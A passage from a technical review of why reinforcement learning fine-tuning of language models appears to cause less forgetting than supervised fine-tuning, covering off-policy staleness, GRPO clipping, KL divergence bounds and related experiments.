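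SDFT is an imperfect stand-in for RL, however. Its teacher is given the example answer and can pull the model towards wording it would rarely choose, whereas a 1-or-0 reward only shifts probability among answers the model already gives. GRPO also stops learning from a prompt once all its sampled answers are right, while SDFT keeps updating the model on every word as long as its predictions differ from the teacher's. RL may therefore tolerate larger steps than SDFT does. Testing this would require repeating Joshi and colleagues' SFT search with GRPO.

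## Reinforcement learning on stale or external data

The main evidence that RL forgets less comes from runs that trained on answers the model had just written. In the GRPO runs of Chen and colleagues, the model wrote a batch of answers, learned from it once and then wrote a new batch. Shenfeld and colleagues used each batch once or twice. Developers rarely work this way, because writing the answers is slow. In the standard GRPO runs in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026), it took 37% to 67% of the training time. Learning from older answers saves much of that time, but if RL forgets less because its answers are fresh, it could also weaken that advantage.

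### How RL stops being on-policy

The simplest cause is reuse. A training system samples answers to a large set of prompts, splits them into batches and makes one update per batch. Only the first update uses on-policy answers, since the model has changed by the second. Tian and colleagues call the number of updates per round of sampling the staleness:

$$\mu = \frac{B_{\text{train}}}{B_{\text{mini}}}$$

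Here *B*_train is the number of prompts in a round and *B*_mini is the number in one update. A system that samples answers to 128 prompts per round and uses 32 prompts per update has a staleness of 4, a common value. Fully on-policy training has a staleness of 1.

Asynchronous systems write answers on some processors while training the model on others. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting lag into updates made while the model is still writing an answer and updates made while the finished answer waits to be used. Suppose version 10 of a model writes the first half of an answer, version 12 writes the second half, and the trainer uses the answer at version 15. Half the tokens are five versions old and half are three, so the average lag is four versions, one from writing and three from waiting.

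Answers can be slightly off-policy even when the model is trained on them immediately. This is because developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

Answers from another model are a more extreme case of off-policy data. A developer might add a stronger model's solutions to problems that the trained model never solves, so that RL has something to reward. Sampling more often from the trained model doesn't make these answers on-policy.

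### The importance ratio and clipping

RL algorithms correct for stale answers with the importance ratio. It compares a token's probability under the current model, π, with its probability under the policy that wrote it, β:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\beta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

For each token, GRPO then maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

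where *A* is the answer's advantage. Clipping replaces any ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest end of the range. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

In the earlier example of five answers, each of the two right answers had an advantage of 1.22. Suppose a token in one of them had probability 0.20 when the model wrote it. If training raises this to 0.22, the ratio is 1.1 and the term is 1.1 × 1.22 = 1.34. If training raises it to 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term would then be 1.83, but the formula uses the clipped term, 1.2 × 1.22 = 1.46, because it is smaller. The clipped term doesn't depend on the current probability, so the token stops influencing the update. In effect, this answer can raise the token's probability only to 0.24.

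For a token in a wrong answer, training lowers the probability from 0.20 and stops at the lower limit of 0.16, where the ratio is 0.8. If other updates have instead raised the probability to 0.30, the smaller term is the unclipped −1.23, so training still lowers the probability.

Clipping therefore restrains movement away from the policy that generated the answers. It doesn't keep the model near the original, because each round of sampling resets the clipping range. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten rounds goes from 0.05 to 0.31. A KL penalty is meant to prevent that kind of drift.

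The correction is also only approximate. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in an answer, and for 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each, the product is about 21,000. Weights of that size make training erratic, so GRPO weights each token by its own ratio alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, prove that the error from this shortcut is at most proportional to

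$$e^{D}-1,\qquad D=\sum_t |\log \rho_t|$$

The bound grows exponentially with the total drift, so the same small change per token can do far more harm in a long answer than in a short one.

When RL trains on another model's answers, the ratio suppresses learning of the unfamiliar steps that the developer wanted to teach. If the other model gave a token probability 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 0.002 and the update almost vanishes. Leaving out the ratio restores the update, but for a correct answer this is just the SFT update multiplied by the advantage.

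### Fresh answers or negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT in where its answers come from, and also in lowering the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two features by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on their chemistry questions with four objectives:

| Source of answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, sampled during training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
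| Other models, collected beforehand | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives right answers an advantage of 1 and wrong ones an advantage of 0. This amounts to SFT on the model's own right answers, with new answers sampled as training proceeds. SimPO trains on pairs, each with a right answer *y_w* and a wrong one *y_l*, and widens the gap between their probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-1\big)\big]$$

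where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They chose SimPO because simply lowering the probability of the wrong answers made training unstable.

In the reported curves, forgetting depended on the source of the answers. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, retained prior abilities about equally well, while SimPO's forgetting was similar to SFT's. At the same accuracy on the new task, the on-policy methods also had a much smaller KL divergence from the original model, which fits the paper's proposed law of forgetting.

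This is good evidence that RL doesn't need negative examples to retain prior abilities. It is weaker evidence about staleness, because the answers in the bottom row were both old and written by other models. Training on a model's own answers from a few hundred updates earlier might give results like those in either row.

Song Lai and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025). Shenfeld and colleagues say it credits negative examples, while Chen and colleagues say it credits an implicit regularizing effect of one way of computing advantages. The four-objective comparison addresses the first version. Chen and colleagues addressed the second by running REINFORCE, a classical RL algorithm that weights each answer by its raw reward instead of comparing it with others in a group.

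When the new task was MMLU or Countdown, REINFORCE forgot nothing. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gained 6.4 to 11.9 points, and their average scores on the older tests rose slightly. IFEval was different:

| Model, trained on IFEval | Method | Gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 |
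| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 |

On Llama, REINFORCE lost more than twice as much as GRPO for nearly the same gain. On Qwen, REINFORCE, an on-policy RL method, lost about half a point for every point gained, while SFT lost about a quarter of a point. However, REINFORCE's gain on Qwen was so small that the two runs are hard to compare.

The MMLU and Countdown results support Chen and colleagues' view that advantages mostly affect how much a model learns. On IFEval, the advantage calculation seems to protect prior abilities too, so Lai and colleagues may have identified a contributing cause. Removing the KL penalty changed the balance of gain and drop only on IFEval, and only for the Llama models.

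### How often the answers need refreshing

With a 1-or-0 reward, REINFORCE is SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled for every update. Chen and colleagues also trained on such answers with less frequent sampling. One version, which they call Self-SFT, is the SFT on the original model's answers described earlier, with five answers per prompt and two epochs of training. The drops for their two smaller models were:

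| Model and new task | SFT on the original model's answers | SFT on a 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

In three of the six rows, training on the model's own answers did more damage than training on the larger model's answers. Using its own answers evidently doesn't protect a model if it wrote them all before training began.

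The other version, Iterative-SFT, sampled new answers at the start of every epoch. Chen and colleagues tested it with Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B on IFEval and MMLU, training until it matched ordinary SFT's accuracy on the new task. Compared with GRPO, forgetting ranged from none to mild. They show these results only as curves, so the exact drops aren't available.

Retention may therefore tolerate a good deal of staleness. The IFEval training set has 13,000 prompts and the batch size was 128, so an epoch would take 508 updates if every prompt contributed five correct answers, and fewer if some contributed less. By the end of an epoch, the answers could be up to a few hundred updates old, compared with a staleness of 4 in standard GRPO. But this was SFT on correct answers, so it never pushed wrong answers down, which is the dangerous part of RL on stale data.

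Iterative-SFT's first round uses answers from the original model, just as Self-SFT does, so the difference between them must arise later, unless it comes from the learning-rate schedule. The second epoch of Self-SFT may do harm because its answers are stale, or because the model has already seen those exact answers once. Sampling new answers from the original model for the second epoch would separate the two explanations.

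As the previous section explains, SFT may have used a much higher learning rate than GRPO, which weakens the comparison between them. Comparing Self-SFT with Iterative-SFT avoids this problem if both used the same rate.

A model can also train on answers from outside itself without forgetting much. Chen and colleagues saved the answers that a model wrote during a GRPO run and used them for SFT, which produced marginally less gain than GRPO itself and only slightly more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of accuracy and forgetting. In both cases, the answers came from a version of the same model that RL had changed only modestly, so these results don't establish that SFT on a stronger model's solutions would cause as little forgetting.

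Chen and colleagues suggest that training on asynchronously sampled answers would also limit forgetting, but they didn't test this. Shenfeld and colleagues say they did not study online off-policy algorithms, which keep sampling new answers but learn from somewhat old ones. Much large-scale RL works this way, so applying either group's findings to it is an extrapolation.

### What stale answers do to RL

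Research on staleness in RL has focused on whether the model still learns the task. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and varied the maximum lag. Larger lags slowed early learning, most clearly at a lag of eight updates. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* reports a similar test with Qwen3-8B-Base, GRPO and two related algorithms, using each round of answers for 4, 8 or 16 updates. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, fell as the number of updates per round rose.

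The remedy proposed there treats some stale tokens as fresh. For each position, the algorithm finds the largest ratio *M* among the likely next tokens and accepts the actual token, whose ratio is ρ, with probability ρ/*M*. If ρ is 1.0 and *M* is 1.25, it accepts the token 80% of the time. When *M* is the largest ratio in the whole vocabulary, accepted tokens follow the current model's distribution exactly, so they need no correction. This method raised accuracy at all three levels of staleness, but accuracy still declined as staleness increased.

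Stale data can also make training collapse. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that staler data made the gradients unstable and sometimes made training fail suddenly. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, also fell faster.

Xi and colleagues trace part of this to clipping. With an upper limit of 1.2, one round can raise a common token in a right answer from 0.5 to 0.6, but a rare one only from 0.01 to 0.012. Common wordings therefore gain far more probability than rare ones, and the model's choices narrow. Wrong answers also dominate the update because they tend to be longer and, early in training, more numerous. Pushing down tokens that are already improbable can then produce enormous gradients. Their method adjusts the clipping limits at every update, aiming for tokens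 from right answers to supply at least 40% of the training signal.

Tian and colleagues went much further, to a staleness of 1,024. Over 4,096 updates, the model wrote new answers only four times. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was:

| Model | GRPO, staleness 4 | GRPO, staleness 1,024 | μ-GRPO, staleness 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
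| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

Ordinary GRPO lost 4 to 9 points at the higher staleness, partly because more and more tokens fell outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 and stopped contributing. When the researchers widened the range to between 0 and 5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned quickly and then collapsed.

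They found that wrong answers containing a token with a ratio below 0.0001 were a warning sign. The current model would almost never write the text up to and including that token. Later tokens can still have ordinary ratios because each ratio is conditional on the preceding text, so GRPO keeps making substantial updates based on text the model would no longer produce. Removing only the tokens with tiny ratios didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did. Their method, μ-GRPO, combines the wider range with a rule that discards any wrong answer containing a token with such a tiny ratio. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and cut total training time by a factor of about 1.5.

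The averages somewhat overstate how well stale training works. Tian and colleagues tested each model every 200 updates and reported its best checkpoint, so a run that collapsed later could still score well. Sampling new answers too rarely also lowered scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 45.7% with a single round of sampling for all 4,096 updates, compared with 48.0% with four rounds.

These four studies measure only the skills that RL was training, mainly mathematics, with some coding and web search, so they can't show whether stale RL forgets as much as SFT. The mechanisms they describe could increase or reduce forgetting. With tight clipping, a stale run makes fewer effective changes, so it may learn less and forget less. With loose clipping, it can keep suppressing wrong answers long after the model has stopped giving them, and the reward does not favor doing this in a way that preserves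 other abilities. A useful experiment would train one model with GRPO at several levels of staleness and compare prior abilities across runs with equal gains on the trained task.

### Forgetting in Natural Language Actor-Critic

One off-policy method did show a loss outside the trained task. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tasks with many steps, such as customer service, where the model talks to a customer and changes orders in a database. A single reward at the end of such a task gives little information about which step went wrong, so the method uses written criticism.

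The same model chooses actions, criticizes them and rewrites them, with a different prompt for each task. After choosing an action, it acts as the critic, predicting what will follow and judging whether the action was a good one. After the next event, it combines what happened with a new prediction, and the critic is trained to match this better-informed assessment. The model also rewrites its action in light of the criticism, and training raises the probability of the rewritten action. This training requires only single steps, which can come from old data. With the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B, a version in which half of each batch was stale scored 0.58 on retail customer service, compared with 0.56 for the version using only fresh data.

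The model receives no specific training for two of these roles, making the better-informed assessment and rewriting the action. It can perform them only because it could already follow instructions. As training went on, it became worse at following the prompts for these two roles. It was also learning from its answers to those prompts, so the decline could compound. Eventually, the training score fell to zero in every run.

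Hong and colleagues usually stopped training before this became noticeable. They also tried adding two KL terms, one for each untrained role, that penalized divergence from the original model's responses to those prompts. The terms prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but this didn't improve the final results much, so they left the terms out of the standard method.

The collapse is a clear case of forgetting, but if it happened in every run, including those on fresh data, stale data can't be the whole explanation. Hong and colleagues didn't measure how much the model would have forgotten under ordinary SFT. Their update is a form of SFT on actions that the model might rarely have chosen without the criticism. In this respect it is closer to SDFT, whose teacher is also a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt, than to GRPO.

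The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶. One of Joshi and colleagues' retuned SFT runs forgot little at that rate, but here it didn't prevent the collapse over a long run, and the added KL terms did. Hong and colleagues knew which prior ability their method depended on, so they could apply the penalty to prompts that used that ability rather than to the training task's prompts.

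## Why staying close to the original model may not protect it

The usual KL penalty measures divergence from the original model on the new task's prompts, and the forgetting law of Shenfeld and colleagues uses divergence on those same prompts to predict how much the model's prior abilities decline. Both rely on the assumption that a model that stays close to the original on new prompts will also stay close on old ones. The main proofs about RL and forgetting don't establish this, and the experiments only partly support it.

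### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Training can pull a model π towards a target distribution π\* by minimizing the KL divergence between them in either direction:

$$\text{forward: } \text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Forward KL divergence averages over answers from the target, and reverse KL divergence averages over the model's own answers. Suppose a target gives probability 0.495 to each of two good answers and 0.01 to a bad one. A limited model can either spread its probability evenly over all three or give 0.98 to one good answer and 0.01 to each of the others. Minimizing forward KL favors the even spread, which has a divergence of 0.36, compared with 1.59 for the concentrated model. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated model, at 0.63 compared with 0.91, so minimizing it favors concentration. A peak in a distribution is called a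 mode, so researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

SFT minimizes forward KL, because its loss equals the forward divergence from the distribution of example answers plus a constant. The link between RL and reverse KL comes from the KL penalty. If *r* is the reward, π₀ the original model and β the strength of the penalty, then maximizing the average reward minus the penalty is the same as minimizing the reverse divergence from

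$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a 1-or-0 reward, this target keeps the original model's relative preferences among right answers and multiplies their odds against wrong ones by e^(1/β). Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.05, which gives a factor of about 485 million. A penalty this light barely changes the target, which is almost the distribution left by discarding the original model's wrong answers.

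The formula sets a target only for prompts in the training set, so it does not determine how the model's answers to other prompts change.

### One bell curve or two

Chen and colleagues compared the two directions directly in a bell-curve simulation, in which RL forgot more than SFT with one curve and less with two. The ideal outcome has 75% of its probability in an old curve centered at −3.0 and 25% in a new curve centered at 3.5.

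The model with one curve started at −3.2, almost on top of the old curve, and could reach the new one only by moving or widening. The SFT objective widened it to cover both curves, which preserved slightly more of its overlap with the old curve than RL did.

The model with two curves started with 75% of its probability in a curve at −3.5 and the rest in a spare curve at 0.5, so RL only had to move the spare curve three units to reach the new task. SFT stretched the spare curve and then drew probability away from the curve at −3.5.

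RL's advantage in this simulation therefore depends on having a spare component close enough to the new task. When Chen and colleagues placed the new curve 4, 5 and 6 units from the spare one, RL also began to cause forgetting as the distance grew. A language model has no labeled spare component, so a developer can't use the simulation to predict whether a particular task is close enough.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove results for the same kind of two-part model. They distinguish between a model that stops producing the old behavior and one whose old behavior gradually changes. Let α be the share of old behavior in the target and *w* its share in the model. If the old and new behaviors don't overlap and the model already represents each one correctly, the losses reduce to

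$$L_{\text{SFT}}=\log\frac{1}{1-w},\qquad L_{\text{RL}}=w\log\frac{w}{\alpha}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha}$$

The SFT loss falls from 1.39 when the old behavior's share *w* is 0.75 to 0.69 at *w* = 0.5 and zero at *w* = 0. Training on new data alone therefore removes the old behavior completely, even though the model represents it perfectly. The RL loss is zero when *w* equals the intended share α, so RL keeps the old behavior at that share.

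Much of the proven difference in this comparison comes from what each method is trained to match, since RL's target includes the old behavior and SFT's data doesn't. Liang and colleagues point out that the result depends on these targets as well as on the two objectives. If α is zero, the RL loss is infinite for any *w* above zero, so RL would drop the old behavior too. If a fraction λ of the SFT data shows the old behavior, SFT's best *w* is λ.

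Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also find that RL's protection depends on how far apart the old and new behaviors are. Under RL, the gradient that changes a correct old component is limited by how much the two behaviors overlap. For bell curves of equal width whose centers are δ standard deviations apart, the overlap measure is

$$e^{-\delta^2/8}$$

This is 0.88 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 4 and 0.01 at 6, so the guarantee is strong only for well-separated behaviors. The guarantee doesn't contradict the finding that RL causes forgetting when the new task is far away, because Chen and colleagues varied the new task's distance from the spare component. In these models, RL is safest when the new task is far from the skills worth keeping but close to something the model can already almost do.

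Small batches can also weaken the protection. If the old behavior makes up 5% of the model's answers, a batch of 32 sampled answers contains none of it about 19% of the time, and the update then resembles training on new data alone. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this old-mode starvation and show that replaying old samples, with suitable weights, prevents it without changing the RL target. An ordinary RL run on one new task includes no old prompts, so it never samples behavior that appears only on those prompts.

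Training on nearly on-policy answers doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its old behaviors. TTT-Discover's objective strongly favors the behavior with the highest reward, so the model can lose the old behavior if the KL penalty is too weak. OAPL trains the model toward a reweighted version of a frozen earlier policy, so it can preserve only behaviors that the earlier policy already had.

### What the convergence proof assumes

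Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL ends at the always-correct policy closest to the original. Their proof treats training as alternating between filtering out the model's wrong answers and fitting the model to the rest. It assumes a finite set of possible answers and a reward of 1 or 0. It also assumes that the available policies form an exponential family, a class of distributions whose logarithms are linear in their parameters apart from a normalizing term. Neural networks generally fail to meet this condition. Every policy in the family must give every answer some probability, and at least one policy must always be right. Each fitting step must be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite total over the whole run.

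Two of these conditions conflict if taken literally, because a policy that gives every answer some probability will sometimes be wrong, unless no wrong answers exist. The result makes more sense as describing a limit that the policy approaches but doesn't reach.

The theorem and the forgetting law also use opposite directions of KL divergence. The theorem minimizes KL(π‖π₀), which averages over the trained model's answers, while the law uses KL(π₀‖π), which averages over the original model's. If the original model gives probability 0.6 to a wrong answer and the trained model gives it zero, KL(π₀‖π) is infinite, no matter how the trained model divides its probability among the right answers. The difference may matter little in practice. In the ParityMNIST experiment, KL(π‖π₀) explained 93% of the variation in forgetting and KL(π₀‖π) explained 96%.

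A larger limitation is that the theorem does not cover old prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues found the link to prior abilities by experiment, and they write that they have no mechanistic explanation for why larger shifts on the new task disrupt prior knowledge. They did find a clue in the toy problem, where individual training steps that caused a larger KL change on the new task also tended to point in the direction that raised the loss on the old clothing pictures.

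### Divergence on old prompts

Luo and colleagues argue that common RL algorithms measure divergence in the wrong place. The penalty in GRPO covers the current task's prompts, whereas forgetting is a change in the answers to earlier tasks' prompts. They derive a limit on the loss from the divergence on those earlier prompts. Let *B* be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, *H* the maximum answer length in tokens, and *D* the average KL divergence per token between the old policy and the new one, measured along answers that the old policy would write. Then

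$$\text{loss on the old task}\;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{HD}{2}}$$

The derivation has three steps. The difference in average reward is at most *B* times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The KL divergence over a whole answer is the average total of the divergences at its tokens, which is *HD*.

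With a 1-or-0 reward and answers of 100 tokens, a *D* of 0.0002 limits the loss in accuracy to 10 percentage points. A *D* of 0.02 gives a limit of 100 points, which guarantees nothing. For answers of 10,000 tokens, which are common in reasoning models, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points would require a *D* of 0.000002. A large *D* also doesn't imply a loss, because a model can reword all its answers without becoming less accurate.

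The bound doesn't include divergence on the new task, which Luo and colleagues say can substitute for *D* only when the new and old tasks are similar enough. For instance, training on financial charts might barely change how a model words its answers about charts but still change its answers to navigation questions, because both depend on the same weights.

GRPO's penalty also measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the bound, averaging over the current model's answers instead of the original model's. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of answer equally often, and the current model never gives one of them. The divergence is only 0.69 in the penalty's direction but infinite in the bound's. The penalty can therefore stay moderate even when the model has completely lost a behavior.

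To test their diagnosis, Luo and colleagues built Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), a method designed to limit divergence on old tasks without storing old data. Near the old weights, this divergence is approximately a sum of squared weight changes, each multiplied by how sensitive the old answers are to that weight. Estimating these sensitivities takes a lot of computation, so CPO instead penalizes further changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks.

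They compared CPO with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, on the five-task sequence described earlier, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model:

| Method | Accuracy right after each task | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 |
| CPO protecting random weights | 69.22 | 56.15 |
| CPO with a penalty on squared changes | 69.68 | 57.36 |
| CPO with a penalty on absolute changes | 69.73 | 67.32 |

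All four versions learned about equally well, so the higher final score in the last row comes from better retention. The second row shows that the choice of weights matters. The third row is a problem for the theory, because the derivation leads to a penalty on squared changes, which helped very little. Luo and colleagues suggest that this penalty lets many small changes accumulate, whereas a penalty on absolute changes keeps most of the protected weights near their old values. CPO also had lower divergence on earlier tasks than GSPO, as intended. These results give the diagnosis some support, but much of the most successful version's advantage comes from penalizing absolute changes, a choice the derivation doesn't explain.

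### Tests of the KL penalty

Chen and colleagues tested whether the penalty explains RL's retention advantage by removing it. The results changed noticeably only for the Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty is not generally necessary, but it can matter for some combinations of model and task. The experiment covers only a light penalty, which by the formula above hardly changes RL's target.

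Shenfeld and colleagues' RL runs on language models also retained prior abilities without a KL penalty. Luo and colleagues say that group credits part of RL's robustness to the penalty, but this confuses the penalty's effect with the group's actual claim, that RL stays close to the original model even when nothing in the objective rewards closeness.

Luo and colleagues tested the penalty on their sequence of five tasks. The last column shows how far average accuracy fell between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence:

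| Model | KL penalty | Right after each task | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | no | 55.90 | 44.29 | 11.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | yes | 48.82 | 42.32 | 6.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | no | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | yes | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |

They conclude that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn, but their results are more favorable to it. With the penalty, accuracy fell by four to five points less at both model sizes. The smaller model may have lost less only because it had learned seven points less, and it finished with a lower score. On the larger model, the penalty reduced learning by less than a point and raised the final score by 3.7 points.

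Much of that improvement came from the navigation task. With the penalty, the larger model reached 53.9% on navigation and later fell to 32.7%. Without it, the model reached 46.1% and fell to 15.3%. More runs would show whether this difference is reliable. The penalty didn't prevent forgetting, since even the run with the penalty lost 6.5 points on average. But RL still forgot much less than SFT, which lost 22.5 points on the same model and tasks.

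OpenAI had met the same problem in its 2022 InstructGPT work. It trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions with PPO, an RL algorithm that GRPO later simplified, using a reward model trained on human preferences. The resulting models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing updates on the original pretraining text into the RL run reduced these declines more than a larger KL penalty did. The larger penalty lowered the reward considerably and still didn't fully restore the reading comprehension scores.

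This fits the idea that protection has to cover the old behavior itself, since pretraining text exercises abilities that instruction prompts may never use. Shenfeld and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that a KL penalty helps against forgetting, which can be true even if the penalty is the weaker remedy. OpenAI's comparison was with GPT-3, so it doesn't show that RL caused as much forgetting as SFT would have.

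### Similar movement, different forgetting

A method that moves the model further on the new task does not always cause more forgetting, which suggests that divergence there is not the only factor. In the runs of Chen and colleagues on their two smallest models, GRPO diverged least and forgot least on every task, as the law predicts. But in four of six comparisons between SFT on the model's own answers and SFT on a larger model's answers, the version that diverged more forgot less. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on MMLU, SFT on its own answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while SFT on a larger model's answers gave a divergence of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points.

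The drop that accompanies a given divergence also varies widely by task. After GRPO on Countdown, that Qwen model dropped only 0.9 points with a divergence of 34.9, more than ten times the divergence that accompanied the 14-point drop on MMLU. Chen and colleagues estimated these divergences from 100 examples each, so noise may explain some of the close comparisons, but it probably doesn't explain this one. A developer therefore can't apply one safe level of divergence to every task.

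Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, compared SFT, RL and on-policy distillation on Qwen3-0.6B-Base. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained starts an answer and learns from a teacher model's continuation. The new task was GSM8K, and the drop is the average over MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Drift compares the text that models write before and after training:

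| Training | Gain | Drop | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | 6.4 | −0.15 | 0.0096 |
| Harsh SFT | −2.8 | 6.35 | 0.0109 |
| Distillation from the harsh SFT model | 1.8 | 1.55 | 0.0109 |
| Distillation from the mild SFT model | 6.4 | 0.60 | 0.0147 |
| RL | 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.0110 |

Harsh SFT, distillation from the model it damaged, and RL drifted almost equally far from the original model, but their scores fell by between 0.20 and 6.35 points. The run that drifted most lost only 0.60 points. Nie attributes the difference to which partial answers the model is trained on. RL and on-policy distillation correct the model on partial answers it writes itself, while SFT uses partial answers from a fixed data set.

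These results don't refute the forgetting law, because drift was measured by comparing simple features of the words in the text, not by KL divergence. This measure can miss changes in meaning or in the model's output probabilities. The harsh SFT run was also meant to do damage, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for five epochs. RL showed no retention advantage over mild SFT, which gained 4 points more, although this comparison used one small model and a deliberately minimal RL setup.

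Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a more direct conflict between divergence and retention. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, and their RL model kept more of its prior abilities than their SFT model despite a larger KL divergence from the original. They give no figures for the divergence, and they measured it on the tests of prior abilities. The forgetting law uses divergence on the new task, so the result doesn't test the law directly. It is stronger evidence against treating divergence on old prompts as a reliable measure of forgetting. It is also consistent with the bound of Luo and colleagues, which sets a maximum for the loss but doesn't predict its size.

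Rojas Nunez and colleagues also made the RL model by training the SFT model further with RL. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of RL after SFT, not of RL alone, and a larger total divergence is less surprising after two rounds of training.

Their own explanation concerns circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behavior. They looked for circuits among the attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. In each model, they replaced heads' activations on a chemistry question with activations from an altered question, and identified the heads where this could change the answer. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the total. The SFT model's circuit contained 52% of these heads, and the RL model's 68%.

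Circuits this large overlap heavily by chance. Randomly choosing as many heads as the SFT circuit has would capture about 46% of the original circuit's heads, and choosing as many as the RL circuit has would capture about 51%. The RL circuit overlaps with the original more than chance would predict, but the SFT circuit barely does. However, the models use these heads for chemistry, the new task, so the study doesn't show that RL preserved the circuits behind the older abilities. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would also show how much of the difference comes from the search itself.

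### When copying a style causes errors

Liang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on overall distance. In their setup, described earlier, a small bias towards certain wordings can be enough to change some answers. The model represents a prompt as a vector *x* and chooses class 1 over class 0 when

$$\langle \Delta\alpha,\,x\rangle+\xi(x)>0$$

Here Δα is the difference between the semantic parts of the two classes, and ξ(*x*) is the highest style score in class 1 minus the highest in class 0. The answer is wrong when the style term has the wrong sign and outweighs the semantic term. If the model starts with no style preferences, an average SFT step changes the style part of token *a*, in the directions irrelevant to the right answer, by

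$$\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\rho(a)-\frac{1}{M}\Big)\mu$$

where η is the learning rate, ρ(*a*) is how often the teacher uses that token when its class is correct, *M* is the number of tokens in the class and μ is the average prompt of the new task. Under RL with exact gradients, the style part doesn't change.

Suppose each class has two wordings, and the teacher prefers one of them 90% of the time in class 1 and 60% of the time in class 0. The preferred token then gains 0.2ημ per step in class 1 and 0.05ημ in class 0. For a borderline prompt with ⟨μ, *x*⟩ = 2, when the number of steps times the learning rate reaches 0.1, the class 1 token's score has risen by roughly 0.04 and the class 0 token's by roughly 0.01. If the correct answer was in class 0 and led by less than 0.03, the model now gets the prompt wrong.

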